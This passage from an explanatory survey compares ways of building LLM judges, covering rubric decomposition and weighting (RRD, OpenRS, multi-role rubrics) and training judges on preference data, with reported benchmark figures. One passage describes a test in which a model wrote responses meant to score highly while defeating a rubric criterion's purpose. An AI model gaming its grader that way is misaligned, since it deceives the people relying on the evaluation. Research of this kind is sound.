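|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the correct 30-day limit | no | yes | 1 | 3 |
| Explains how to start the return | yes | yes | 1 | 2 |
| Says whether the customer gets a refund or credit | yes | no | 1 | 1 |
| Has a friendly tone | yes | no | 1 | 1 |

The judge answers the four questions about reply A without giving an overall opinion, then does the same for reply B. A program combines the answers in a weighted sum:

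S = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ

Here gₖ is 1 if the response meets criterion k and 0 if it does not, and wₖ is the weight of that criterion. With equal weights, reply A scores 3/4, or 0.75, and beats reply B, which scores 0.50. With the graded weights, A scores 4/7, or 0.57, and loses to B, which scores 5/7, or 0.71. The judge's answers are the same in both cases. Equal weights are the usual choice, while the graded ones reflect the view that a wrong deadline does more harm than a cold tone.

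The evaluator can choose the criteria's weights by hand, have a model propose them, or learn them by fitting a layer to human labels. The choice matters less for ranking whole systems, because differences on single responses tend to average out. In *CalibratedRubric*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) ranked systems that write financial research reports, once with equal weights and once with criteria about actionable advice counted five times in tasks that support a decision. Both rankings had a correlation of 0.88 with a human ranking.

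### Why several narrow questions might beat one broad one

A judge can check whether a reply gives the 30-day limit by looking at the policy, but to rate the reply's overall quality, it must first decide which qualities matter. Narrow questions also let mistakes cancel out, since a judge that misreads one criterion may still judge the others correctly.

Early methods used these ideas to different degrees. G-Eval (2023) had GPT-4 write evaluation steps for one quality at a time, such as coherence, and then give a score. It produced finer scores by averaging the possible ones, weighted by the model's probability for each, so a 60% probability of a 4 and 40% of a 3 gave 3.6. In G-Eval's own tests on SummEval, the written steps raised the average Spearman correlation with human ratings from about 0.50 to 0.51. Branch-Solve-Merge (2023) had a model list criteria for the particular question, assess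 the responses on each one separately, and merge the assessments. CheckEval (2024) turned each quality into a checklist of yes-or-no questions.

At Meta, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, set out a statistical argument for using many criteria. They treat each criterion as a vote for one of two responses. In the simplest case, all votes have the same average tendency μ towards the better response, the same variance σ², and the same correlation ρ between their errors. The probability that m votes together pick the worse response is then at most

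exp(−mμ² / (2σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]))

Each new criterion lowers this limit if the errors are unrelated, but if they have correlation ρ, m criteria count as only m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 21 criteria count as three. Suppose each criterion alone picks the better response 60% of the time. A majority of 21 independent criteria would be right about 83% of the time, but a majority of three only about 65%. Adding more criteria with the same correlation would hardly help, because they would never count as more than about 3.3 independent ones.

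The argument also assumes that every criterion favours the better response at least slightly. A criterion that favours the worse one makes the total less accurate.

### RRD: splitting criteria until they separate good responses

Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), which Shen and colleagues published in February 2026, builds a new rubric for every prompt. It tries to find informative, distinct criteria without human labels.

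In RRD, a model first reads the prompt and eight sample responses, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and proposes about seven criteria. If more than two responses meet a criterion, it counts as too broad and the model splits it. For a question about inflation, the model might split "explains the causes" into separate criteria for energy prices and wage growth.

Two filters then remove unsuitable criteria. The first discards any criterion that favours a response from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over one from GPT-4o. The assumption that GPT-4o's response is better stands in for a human label, and Shen and colleagues recommend switching this filter off where people may prefer the weaker model's behaviour, such as greater caution or brevity. The second filter uses a model to remove criteria that largely repeat others. The cycle of splitting and filtering stops after 15 rejected proposals,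 by which time the average rubric has about 20 criteria.

Finally, RRD reduces the weight of criteria that tend to give the same result:

w ∝ Σ^(−1/2) · 1

Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the criteria's results vary together, and **1** is a column of ones. Estimating Σ requires only unlabelled responses. Suppose three criteria have equal variance, the first two have a correlation of 0.8, and the third is uncorrelated with either. The third receives a weight of 1 and the others about 0.75 each, so the correlated pair counts for 1.49 instead of 2. This reduces double counting but does not remove it. As the correlation approaches 1, the pair becomes one criterion worded two ways, yet its combined weight falls only to 1.41, so RRD still needs the filter for repeated criteria.

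Shen and colleagues tested two judges on 350 pairs from JudgeBench, whose labels record correctness, and on 10,200 human preferences from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). The same model wrote the criteria and judged the responses. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Criteria | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
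| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written with sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| RRD, weights proposed by a model | 72.4 | 72.6 | 63.5 | 69.7 |
| RRD, correlation-based weights | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

The PPE columns matter most for agreement with people. There, the full method beat the judge with no rubric by 6.6 points with GPT-4o and 4.0 with Llama, a good result for a method that uses no human labels. No other approach in the study improved on the judge with no rubric on PPE. *Chasing the Tail*, an earlier method that refines criteria by contrasting strong responses, scored 66.4% and 66.3%, slightly below the judges with no rubric. For Llama, the correlation-based weights added 2.7 points, more than the 1.3 points that splitting and filtering had added over the judge with no rubric.

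The largest gain, 17.7 points for GPT-4o on JudgeBench, depended heavily on sample responses from Gemini. When all the samples came from GPT-4o, the full method reached 62.3%, only 6.7 points above the judge with no rubric. With samples from Gemini alone, it reached 72.4%. Criteria written from a stronger model's solutions may contain the correct answer or the key steps towards it, so part of the gain probably has the same cause as the benefit Zheng and colleagues saw from reference answers.

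### Why criteria written from the prompt alone do harm

GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 12 points on both benchmarks when it used its own criteria without sample responses. On JudgeBench, both judges did worse than chance. In Li and colleagues' test on code, a judge using invented criteria also did worse than a plain judge.

Shen and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to generic criteria that distract the judge or add noise. A model that writes criteria without seeing any answers tends to list qualities that most competent answers share, such as clear organisation. If both responses meet every criterion, they tie, even when the judge could have picked the better one by reading them directly. Such ties may explain how accuracy fell below 50%.

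Criteria can also reward the wrong answer. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for an analysis of the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ. In a rubric from a single generic evaluator, the three criteria with the highest weights were listing all the companies, describing each one's strategy and analysing each one's history. Together these made up 9 of the 19 points. A sensible answer would explain that full coverage is impractical and propose a smaller selection, so it would lose nearly half the points. An answer that went through a few famous companies one by one could pass. The rubric followed the wording of the request without taking into account whether anyone could fulfil it.

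Criteria work better when the model writing them is given even one sample response. Fu and colleagues used the open model GPT-OSS-120B both to write the criteria and to judge with them. Including a sample response in the writing step raised accuracy from 56.5% to 67.8% on JudgeBench and from 43.3% to 52.8% on PPE.

### Criteria from contrasts and from several viewpoints

To write criteria that separate the responses at hand, a judge could first look for how they differ. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenRS, a method from Alibaba that does this for every pair. A judge model lists the differences in meaning between the two responses, then writes weighted criteria about those differences. A general document called a meta-rubric sets out how to choose criteria and which failures are unacceptable. For each criterion, the judge gives a mark vₖ from −2, if the first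 response is worse, to 2, if it is better. A program then calculates the weighted average Σ wₖvₖ / Σ wₖ, where wₖ is the weight of criterion k. The judge compares each pair in both orders, and conflicting results count as a tie.

Jia and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn, with Qwen3-235B as the judge. The table gives accuracy in per cent on RewardBench 2, a collection of accepted and rejected responses, and on about 1,200 Chinese comparisons from PPE.

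| Version | RewardBench 2 | PPE (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|
| Full OpenRS | 90.7 | 82.3 |
| Both responses visible, but no list of differences | 88.9 | 80.6 |
| Criteria written from the prompt alone | 86.2 | 75.5 |
| Each response scored separately | 86.1 | 76.2 |
| Original meta-rubric, before refinement | 85.4 | 74.6 |

On the Chinese comparisons, the full method scores 6.8 points higher than criteria written from the prompt alone. Seeing both responses accounts for 5.1 of those points, and the explicit list of differences adds the other 1.7, which is small for a test of this size. Going back to the original meta-rubric lowers the score most. Jia and colleagues refined that rubric using about 2,000 human preferences for the general part and a further set for the Chinese categories. OpenRS leaves the judge's weights unchanged, but much of its accuracy still comes from human labels.

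With the smaller Qwen3-8B as judge, OpenRS averaged 82.6% over four benchmarks. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scoring model trained from the same base on 26 million preference pairs, averaged 77.6%. OpenRS's advantage came entirely from JudgeBench and RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small errors in content. On the Chinese human preferences, Skywork-Reward-V2 scored higher, with 76.4% against 73.5%.

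A judge that reads both responses before it writes the criteria may already favour one of them and choose criteria that justify that preference. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. If it happens often, the separate marks are a misleading record of how the judge reached its verdict, even when the verdict is right.

Fu and colleagues avoid this by having a model write the criteria before the comparison. The model takes the roles of user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist in turn. In each role, it reads the prompt and one sample response, then writes three to seven yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 3. A program pools the lists and removes exact duplicates.

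Using five roles beat the single-evaluator rubrics and *Chasing the Tail* with all five judges on all three benchmarks. To test whether the gain came from having a longer rubric, the team also ran the single evaluator five times with the small model Qwen2.5-3B and pooled the results. On JudgeBench, one run scored 40.9%, five pooled runs 45.1%, and the five roles 55.1%, so most of the improvement came from the different viewpoints, at least for this weak model. On PPE, the benefit shrank as judges improved, and the best judge, GPT-OSS-120B, rose only from 54.4% with *Chasing the Tail* to 57.8% with the five roles. The team did not compare these figures with the same judges using no rubric, which was the harder baseline to beat in Shen and colleagues' experiment.

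### Agreement between judges and agreement with people

Several methods choose criteria without human labels, by checking whether different judge models answer them alike. *From Structure to Validity* (2026), for instance, compares ways of splitting a criterion by having two judges apply each version to six responses. It favours versions on which the judges' scores are similar and follow the same pattern across responses. Agreement between models is worth checking because criteria that suit one model may not suit another. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that generated rubrics are consistent within one model but vary greatly across models.

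Chen and colleagues tested this kind of selection on legal tasks with human labels. For each criterion they counted the responses on which all the judges agreed, and calculated

(1 + number with full agreement) / (2 + number assessed)

The added 1 and 2 keep a criterion from getting an extreme score after only a few responses. Keeping criteria that scored at least 0.8 raised the judges' kappa with people from 0.604 to 0.743. Part of this rise is expected, because dropping the questions on which graders disagree leaves easier ones. The rise does not show that the overall verdict on a response moved closer to a lawyer's. A criterion's score also had a correlation of only 0.127 with how well the judges matched people on it. The judges answered "yes" 56 to 63% of the time, compared with 47% for people, and selecting criteria for agreement cannot correct a leniency that all the judges share.

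Roy and colleagues found a similar gap with rubrics intended for many prompts. They compared six methods of producing such rubrics on four sets of preference data, with 3,000 held-out pairs in each. AgentEval writes a few broad criteria from a description of the task. It had the highest agreement between judges, with an alpha of 0.58, and its accuracy on preferences was 68.2%. Auto-Rubric had the lowest alpha, 0.32, but the highest accuracy, 68.7%. On one dataset, only 3% of Auto-Rubric's 20 criteria, or fewer than one, applied to the average prompt, so the judge's choices must have depended mostly on the model rather than the rubric.

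Roy and colleagues' own method, PReMISE, extracts criteria from 1,000 preference pairs and merges similar ones. Its first version chose the criteria that most often distinguished the two responses, and its accuracy was only 65.0%. Such criteria don't always predict which response is preferred. Length, for example, differs in many pairs, but the longer response is preferred only about half the time. Accuracy rose to 68.6% when they kept only criteria on which the preferred response usually scored higher. With Qwen3-32B, the smallest of their three judges, this version was still less accurate than using no rubric.

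### How decomposition fails, and what the remedies achieve

A weighted sum gives no credit for a quality that the rubric omits. Selecting among existing criteria cannot add that quality, as Chen and colleagues note of their own method. Splitting broad criteria and adding viewpoints widen the range of qualities covered, and the gains from RRD and the five roles suggest that they recover some of what was missing. Both approaches are still limited to criteria that a model generates. Where people care about something unusual, human labels are more likely to reveal it, as they did for AutoCalibrate and SPEAR.

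Longer rubrics are more likely to count the same point twice, and defenders of decomposition disagree about whether that is always a fault. Fu and colleagues deliberately keep criteria that differ only in wording, because they think a point raised by several roles is probably important. Shen and colleagues remove such criteria or reduce their weight, and their evidence is stronger. When they let RRD continue until it had rejected 20 proposals, accuracy on JudgeBench fell to 66.3% with equal weights but stayed at 73.1% with correlation-based weights. Agreement between roles played by a single model is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent people, because the roles share the model's habits. Many criteria can be dropped when the goal is to rank systems. In one group of financial tasks, Chen and colleagues needed 49 well-chosen criteria to approximate the full ranking, compared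 with 131 chosen at random.

A weighted sum always lets merits make up for faults, even when a fault is too serious for that. With equal weights, the reply that invented a 60-day limit won because it was friendly and complete. To prevent this, Roy and colleagues edit the criteria to cap the score after a serious fault or to state what should earn no credit. They tested the edits with a model that wrote responses designed to score highly while defeating a criterion's purpose. The share that succeeded fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, but the judge's accuracy in predicting people's preferences on ordinary responses stayed at about 65%.

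A harder problem is that some qualities belong only to the whole. A story can have believable characters, a consistent plot and good sentences, and still be dull. Adding the criterion "holds the reader's interest" brings back a broad question, as uncertain as the overall score it was meant to replace. The results on the legal tasks suggest that a total can also miss finer differences. Rubric scores rose with the intended quality level of the responses, but Chen and colleagues could reliably separate fewer than 10% of the pairs.

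Criteria can also conflict, as completeness and brevity often do. When a judge reads a list of criteria and gives a single verdict, it resolves such conflicts using unstated weights. OpenRS prevents this by combining the scores for each criterion outside the judge, though Jia and colleagues did not test that step by itself.

Roy and colleagues tested whether marking criteria separately helps. Their judges either read the rubric and chose a response directly, or scored every criterion before choosing. Scoring first raised accuracy by an average of only 0.3 points across seven rubrics and three judges. It raised accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-32B, the least accurate judge, and by 0.2 for DeepSeek-V3, but lowered it by 0.6 for Kimi K2.5, the most accurate. Differences this small could be due to chance. The judge made the final choice itself in both formats, so combining the scores with fixed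 weights might still help. Replacing poorly chosen criteria with better ones raised accuracy by 3.6 points in the same experiment, so finding the right criteria seems to matter much more than having the judge score them one at a time.

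## The case for training: fine-tuning a judge on preference data

People who favour training doubt that anyone can write down everything a good judge needs to know. An editor may see at once which of two opening paragraphs is better and still struggle to explain why. *Who Validates the Validators?* describes a similar difficulty among people who kept changing their criteria as they graded.

People labeling preferences can choose an answer without explaining why. Over thousands of choices, the labels show how much a factual error matters compared with a dull style, or when a long answer becomes too long. Training changes the judge's weights until its choices resemble the labels, and weights can hold far more small patterns than a prompt can. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, add that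 a better rubric does not teach the model a subject or fit it to the people whose preferences it should predict.

The other half of the case is about control. *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) objects that nobody outside the company can inspect a commercial judge, that the company can change it without notice, and that it is expensive. At 2023 prices, using GPT-4 to evaluate four models, each in four sizes, on 1,000 items could cost over $2,000. *PandaLM* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) adds that sending data to another company risks leaks. An organisation that holds the weights of its own judge avoids that risk and can repeat an earlier evaluation with the same judge.

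### How labels change a judge's weights

Developers use four main training methods, which differ in what an example contains and what the training rewards.

A scalar reward model returns a single number for each response instead of text. Each training example has a prompt x, the response that a person chose (y⁺) and the one they rejected (y⁻). The usual objective comes from a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It links the probability of a preference to the difference between two scores:

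P(y⁺ preferred) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score the model gives a response. The Bradley-Terry loss for the example is −log P, which is small when the model scores the chosen response much higher than the rejected one.

Suppose the model scores reply A at 1.2 and reply B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 0.69. If the person chose A, the loss is 0.37 and training moves the scores a little further apart. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.17 and training moves the scores closer together, with a gradient more than twice as large.

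Adding 10 to both scores would not change the predicted preference, so a score of 1.2 only has meaning relative to the score of another response to the same prompt. The formula also determines how preferences combine. If people prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, it implies that they prefer A to C 84% of the time, which may not be true of a real group. A scalar reward model also gives no reasons for its scores.

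Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to write judgements. The input contains the task, one or two responses and often a rubric, and the target is a complete written judgement with its verdict. The loss adds up how improbable the model found each token of that target:

loss = −Σ log p(wₜ | input, w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

The target judgements must be written, usually by a stronger model. The loss also weights all tokens equally. The verdict may be only one token in a 200-token judgement, so a model can lower its loss considerably by copying the stronger model's phrasing while still picking the wrong response.

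The order in which a judge learns to write its score and its reasons matters too. Prometheus, the judge that Kim and colleagues trained, writes its feedback before the score, so the score can draw on the feedback. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) puts the scores first, so a user can stop the model before it writes its reasons. The smallest version of the judge could compare 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight A100 graphics processors. Zhu and colleagues also trained the judge on copies of the examples with the two responses and their scores swapped, so that it would learn to ignore which response came first.

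Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of judgements. For one input q, y⁺ is now a correct judgement and y⁻ an incorrect one:

loss = −log σ(β [log(π(y⁺|q) / π₀(y⁺|q)) − log(π(y⁻|q) / π₀(y⁻|q))])

Here π(y|q) is the probability that the judge in training would write judgement y, π₀ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the judge made before this stage, and β is a constant. The loss has the same form as Bradley-Terry's, except that the score of a judgement is how much more likely it has become since the stage began. A developer can use incorrect judgements to target a specific fault. For example, the developer can discourage a preference for long answers by pairing a sound judgement with one that chose the longer answer because of its length.

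With reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own reasoning and verdict, and a program rewards it if the verdict matches the label. Nobody has to write a model judgement, so this method can learn from a bare human vote. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several judgements of the same input and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

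Suppose six of eight judgements reach the right verdict and get a reward of 1, and the other two get 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right judgement has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less so. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the judge learns nothing from that example. The reward also ignores the quality of the reasoning, and when there are two possible verdicts, a guess gets full reward half the time.

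### The first trained judges learned from GPT models

Four judges from 2023 established the approach. The table gives model sizes in billions of parameters.

| Judge | Base model | Training data | Who supplied the judgements | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | LLaMA (7, 70) | 300,000 comparisons | GPT-3.5 | Pairwise, with ties and a short reason |
| JudgeLM | Vicuna (7, 13, 33) | 100,000 comparisons | GPT-4 | Scores for two responses, then reasons |
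| Auto-J | Llama 2 Chat (13) | Queries and responses from 58 kinds of task | GPT-4, guided by handwritten criteria | Pairwise or pointwise, with a critique |
| Prometheus | Llama 2 Chat (7, 13) | 100,000 responses | GPT-4 | Pointwise from 1 to 5, with a rubric and a reference answer |

In all four cases, a GPT model wrote the judgements that the new judge learned to imitate. Wang and colleagues report that they trained PandaLM on GPT-3.5's judgements because human labels would have cost too much, and that people labelled only the test set. They discarded training examples on which GPT-3.5 changed its verdict when they swapped the order of the responses. Later papers sometimes misreport where the training labels came from. *JudgeBench* (2024), for example, describes PandaLM as trained on crowdsourced human preferences.

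Prometheus's labels are unusual because the score came before the response. Kim and colleagues wrote 50 rubrics and had GPT-4 expand them to 1,000. For each instruction, GPT-4 then wrote one response meant to deserve each score from 1 to 5, along with matching feedback. This gave 20,000 examples of every score, so the judge could not do well by favouring a common score. Each label is therefore the score GPT-4 was aiming for, and no one graded the responses independently.

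What a judge's agreement rate means depends on who supplied the labels. Zhu and colleagues report that JudgeLM agrees with its teacher, GPT-4, more than 90% of the time, and compare this with the 82% agreement between people on MT-Bench. The two figures aren't comparable, because a model trained to imitate GPT-4 can agree with it very closely without being any closer to people. JudgeLM came close to its teacher but also inherited its level of disagreement with people. On PandaLM's test set, which people labelled, the smallest JudgeLM agreed with them on 65% of items and GPT-4 on 66%, according to figures from Zhu and colleagues that *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reproduces.

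The first generation is therefore good evidence that a small model can learn much of a large one's judging ability. It is almost no evidence that labels carry standards people cannot express, since hardly any of what these judges learned came directly from people. Prometheus even depends on written standards, and its training taught it to follow scoring instructions. When it was given a rubric and a reference answer, its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.897 with human raters' scores on 45 rubrics, about the same as GPT-4's 0.882 and far above GPT-3.5's 0.392.

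### Judges trained to reason

By 2025 developers had begun to use reinforcement learning to train judges that reason before they decide. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned many kinds of prompt, including ones with no single correct answer, into judging tasks with a known right verdict. They rewarded the judge for reaching that verdict and added incentives against bias. Without instructions on how to reason, the judge learned to outline criteria, write its own reference answer for comparison and recheck whether the responses were correct. Other researchers had written much the same techniques into prompts by hand. On some benchmarks J1 did better than DeepSeek's R1, a larger general-purpose reasoning model.

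*RM-R1* (2025) describes a judge that identifies the type of task, writes a rubric with reasons, and then chooses the better response. Its developers used supervised training on good examples of reasoning, then reinforcement learning. They found that both training stages and the step of identifying the task type were necessary.

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) combined three of the training methods to build their judge, FairJudge. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to apply a stated rubric. DPO then trains it to prefer sound judgements to ones swayed by answer order, length or formatting. Finally, GRPO encourages pointwise scores and pairwise verdicts that agree with each other. In this stage, a pairwise verdict earns 2 points if it matches the order of the reference scores. A pointwise score earns 2 points if it is exact, 1 if it is off by one, and 0 otherwise.

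The training set has about 16,000 examples, built from selected JudgeLM records. Yang and colleagues removed comparisons in which both answers were bad or invalid, and raised the share of hard comparisons from 6% to 17%. On PandaLM's human-labelled test set, the 8-billion-parameter version agreed with people on 76.8% of items, up from 69.6% before training. Qwen2.5-72B, a prompted model nine times as large, reached 72.8%.

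Agreement fell to 74.1% without the supervised stage, 75.7% without DPO and 74.5% without GRPO. With about 1,000 test items, differences this small could partly be due to chance, but every version clearly beat the untrained model. Training had a smaller effect on consistency. FairJudge's pointwise and pairwise judgements agreed in 66% of cases, up from 61%, so they still conflicted about a third of the time.

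FairJudge's reference scores ultimately come from GPT-4, yet training made the model agree more with people. One possible reason is that GPT-4's errors are partly random, so a model trained on thousands of its scores learns the general pattern and loses some of the noise. The contrasts in the DPO stage could also remove GPT-4 biases that people do not share. Yang and colleagues did not repeat the process with human labels, which is the experiment that would matter most to defenders of training.

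### Judges trained to write and apply rubrics

Shen and colleagues found in their work on decomposition that criteria can make a judge worse when a model writes them from the prompt alone. Several teams have responded by training the model that writes the criteria, using preference labels to show which ones matter.

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) uses a model to read a prompt with the preferred and rejected responses and write criteria that explain the preference. Some criteria are "hard rules" stated in the request, and others are "principles" that describe more general qualities. If the request is to describe a vivid character in fewer than two paragraphs, the length limit is a hard rule and original expression is a principle. The same model then judges the pair with its new rubric, and the researchers discard the rubric if the verdict contradicts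 the label.

The remaining examples train two copies of Qwen3-8B. One learns to write a rubric from the prompt alone, and the other learns to choose a response using that rubric. Xu and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, later added reinforcement learning. They alternate between training the judge while the rubric writer stays fixed and training the writer while the judge stays fixed. Both receive a reward when the judge's verdict matches the label, so the writer learns to produce criteria that help this particular judge. The judge receives an additional reward for addressing every criterion.

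The table shows percentage accuracy averaged over ten tests and separately for one of them, HelpSteer3. HelpSteer3 is a dataset of human preferences from NVIDIA. OpenRubrics and the method of Xu and colleagues both start from Qwen3-8B.

| Judge | Average of ten tests | HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to write a rubric and judge | 57.7 | 60.8 |
| OpenRubrics (supervised training) | 70.1 | 67.0 |
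| Xu and colleagues (with reinforcement learning) | 74.8 | 69.8 |
| RM-R1, 32 billion parameters | 74.0 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted without a rubric | 64.9 | 70.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted with a rubric from GPT-4.1 mini | 71.3 | 71.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 78.5 | 70.6 |

Supervised learning alone raised the same 8-billion-parameter model's average by 12.4 points. That put it well above the commercial judge with no rubric and slightly below the one with a rubric. Taking the majority of five verdicts raised the OpenRubrics judge to 73.0% and the reinforcement-trained one to 76.2%.

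The average gain of 12.4 points overstates how much closer the judge moved to human taste. More than half of it comes from two parts of RewardBench 2, which test whether a response follows precise instructions and stays on topic. On the other eight tests, the average rose from about 66% to 73%. Half of the ten tests are about explicit requirements, such as a length limit, that anyone could put in a prompt.

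HelpSteer3 is closer to the kind of test that defenders of training have in mind. The two trained versions of Qwen3-8B gained 6 and 9 points on it but stayed below all three prompted commercial judges. The larger RM-R1 beat the best commercial judge by 4 points, the strongest result for training in the table. The comparison has no untrained version of that model, so its lead could come from training, size or both. The commercial judges were also inexpensive models from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

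Xu and colleagues found that training the rubric writer before the judge lowered average accuracy from 74.8% to 72.4%, which they attribute to the noisy feedback a weak judge gives the writer. Removing the reward for addressing every criterion lowered it to 72.6%. In both cases, accuracy on precise instructions fell from 42% to about 25%, so the judge seems to need specific training to check each requirement.

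*CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, March 2026) separates the benefit of training the rubric writer from the benefit of training the judge. A large teacher model, Qwen3-235B, analyses both responses on the qualities that matter for the task and supports each point with a quotation. It then condenses the differences into a short rubric. The team used 3,000 of these rubrics to train Qwen3-8B as a rubric writer, and another 3,000 examples to train a second copy as the judge. The table gives the average accuracy on three benchmarks.

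| Version, all based on Qwen3-8B | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained judge, no rubric | 76.4 |
| Rubric writer trained without the analysis step | 79.0 |
| Trained rubric writer, untrained judge | 85.8 |
| Trained rubric writer, trained judge | 87.0 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the rubric writer. Training the judge as well added only 1.2 points. In one example, a user asked for an executive summary of a company's website. The untrained judge preferred a long, neatly formatted answer that broke off mid-sentence. With a rubric that required a complete summary, it chose the shorter answer. The method also needed little data, since a rubric writer trained on 1,000 rubrics reached 85.6% and one trained on 12,000 reached 86.0%.

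Unlike the rubric-writing model in OpenRubrics, this one reads both responses before it writes the criteria. It may therefore do part of the judging itself, by choosing criteria that the better response already meets. The result still weakens the contrast between instructions and training, because the untrained judge receives only text that a person could read or edit, but a model trained on preference data wrote that text.

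### What human preference data contain

Human preference datasets differ in the instructions given to raters. Annotators for NVIDIA's HelpSteer series follow guidelines. In the earlier versions, they rate responses on several named qualities, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and in HelpSteer3 they also compare pairs. In Chatbot Arena, the public website that Zheng and colleagues described alongside MT-Bench, visitors ask two unnamed models their own question and vote for the better answer or declare a tie. Arena votes suit the argument about unspoken standards better, because voters follow no rubric and rarely give a reason. This also means that a vote may depend on correctness, tone or how impressive an answer looks, and the data do not record which.

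Many datasets used to train judges are described as preference data but contain few human choices. OpenRubrics, for example, draws on UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from AI models, and on Magpie, a synthetic collection. Programs check which response meets the requirements in instruction-following tasks, and reward models rank the responses in science and medicine. One of the sources includes HelpSteer2, an earlier version of NVIDIA's dataset, which supplies most of the human preferences.

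Human labels also contain errors and disagreements. When Wang and colleagues built PandaLM's test set, three people labelled each of about 2,500 comparisons. The team dropped those with widely divergent labels and kept about 1,000, with kappas between 0.85 and 0.88. The agreement rates of 65% to 77% for JudgeLM and FairJudge therefore apply to cases that people found fairly clear. Machine labels are unstable in other ways, and Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-4 changed its scores on most comparisons when they gave it a reference answer.

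Random labelling errors do less damage than their frequency suggests. If 90% of people really prefer answer A to answer B and a fifth of the labels are wrong at random, 74% of the labels will still favour A. Training on these labels makes the difference between the answers look smaller, but leaves A ahead. More labels can make up for the lost precision, but they only reinforce a bias that the labellers share. If hurried voters tend to favour longer answers, a judge trained on a million of their votes will learn to favour longer answers too.

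### Training on the split instead of the winner

Most training sets treat all disagreement between people as error, though some of it isn't. Suppose six of ten people prefer answer B. The dataset records only that B won, just as it would if all ten had preferred B, so a judge trained on these labels learns to be equally confident in both cases. Li, Li and colleagues argue that qualified people often disagree because they define the problem differently or hold different values. They want a judge to report the share of people who would prefer B.

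They tried two ways of teaching this. When several labels exist for each pair, supervised fine-tuning can use the observed share as its target. When there is only one vote per pair, reinforcement learning can reward the judge with a formula based on the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of forecasts:

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the judge assigns to B, and y is 1 if the voter chose B and 0 otherwise. If 70% of people prefer B, a judge that always outputs 100% earns an average reward of 0.70, one that outputs 50% earns 0.75, and one that outputs 70% earns 0.79. The true share earns the highest average reward, so the judge can learn how people are divided even though it never sees two votes on the same pair.

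The experiment gave each method 50,000 labels. Supervised fine-tuning used 5,000 pairs with ten labels each, while reinforcement learning used 50,000 pairs with one label each. The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which took on a randomly chosen persona for each label to imitate a varied population. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a judge gave the same verdict after the two responses were swapped.

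| Method | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted for a probability | 73 | 50 |
| Prompted to reason first | 81 | 64 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on shares | 84 | 83 |
| Reinforcement learning on single votes | 89 | 90 |

Before training, Qwen's verdicts changed with the order of the answers half the time. This position bias fell sharply after training, but both training sets included every pair in both orders, a remedy Zhu and colleagues also used for JudgeLM. The main comparison has no judge trained on single winners from the same data, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from learning the split and how much from seeing both orders.

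Reinforcement learning also matched the majority verdict more often than supervised fine-tuning, by 87% to 83% for Gemma and 86% to 83% for Qwen. Li, Li and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget is better spent on one label for each of many pairs than on many labels for each of a few. This is plausible, but the two groups differed in training method as well as data.

A judge may not always need training to estimate how people's preferences split. For Gemma, the average squared error between the predicted and actual shares was 0.116 using the untrained model's probabilities directly. Rescaling those probabilities with a single fitted number reduced the error to 0.084, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 0.076. But rescaling left Gemma's agreement with the majority at 81%, because it changes how confident a verdict is but not which response wins.

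The researchers also tested the trained judges on PandaLM's human labels. After reinforcement learning, Gemma and Qwen both agreed with people on about 73% of items, compared with 66% for GPT-4. But Qwen scored lower than GPT-4 on F1 (0.56 against 0.62), which here gives equal weight to wins for either response and to ties. This is probably because a judge trained to state a probability rarely produces an exact tie. The researchers did not test the untrained Gemma and Qwen models on these labels, so the results don't show how much training improved their agreement with people.

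## A third position: keep the judge unchanged and fit a small model to its scores

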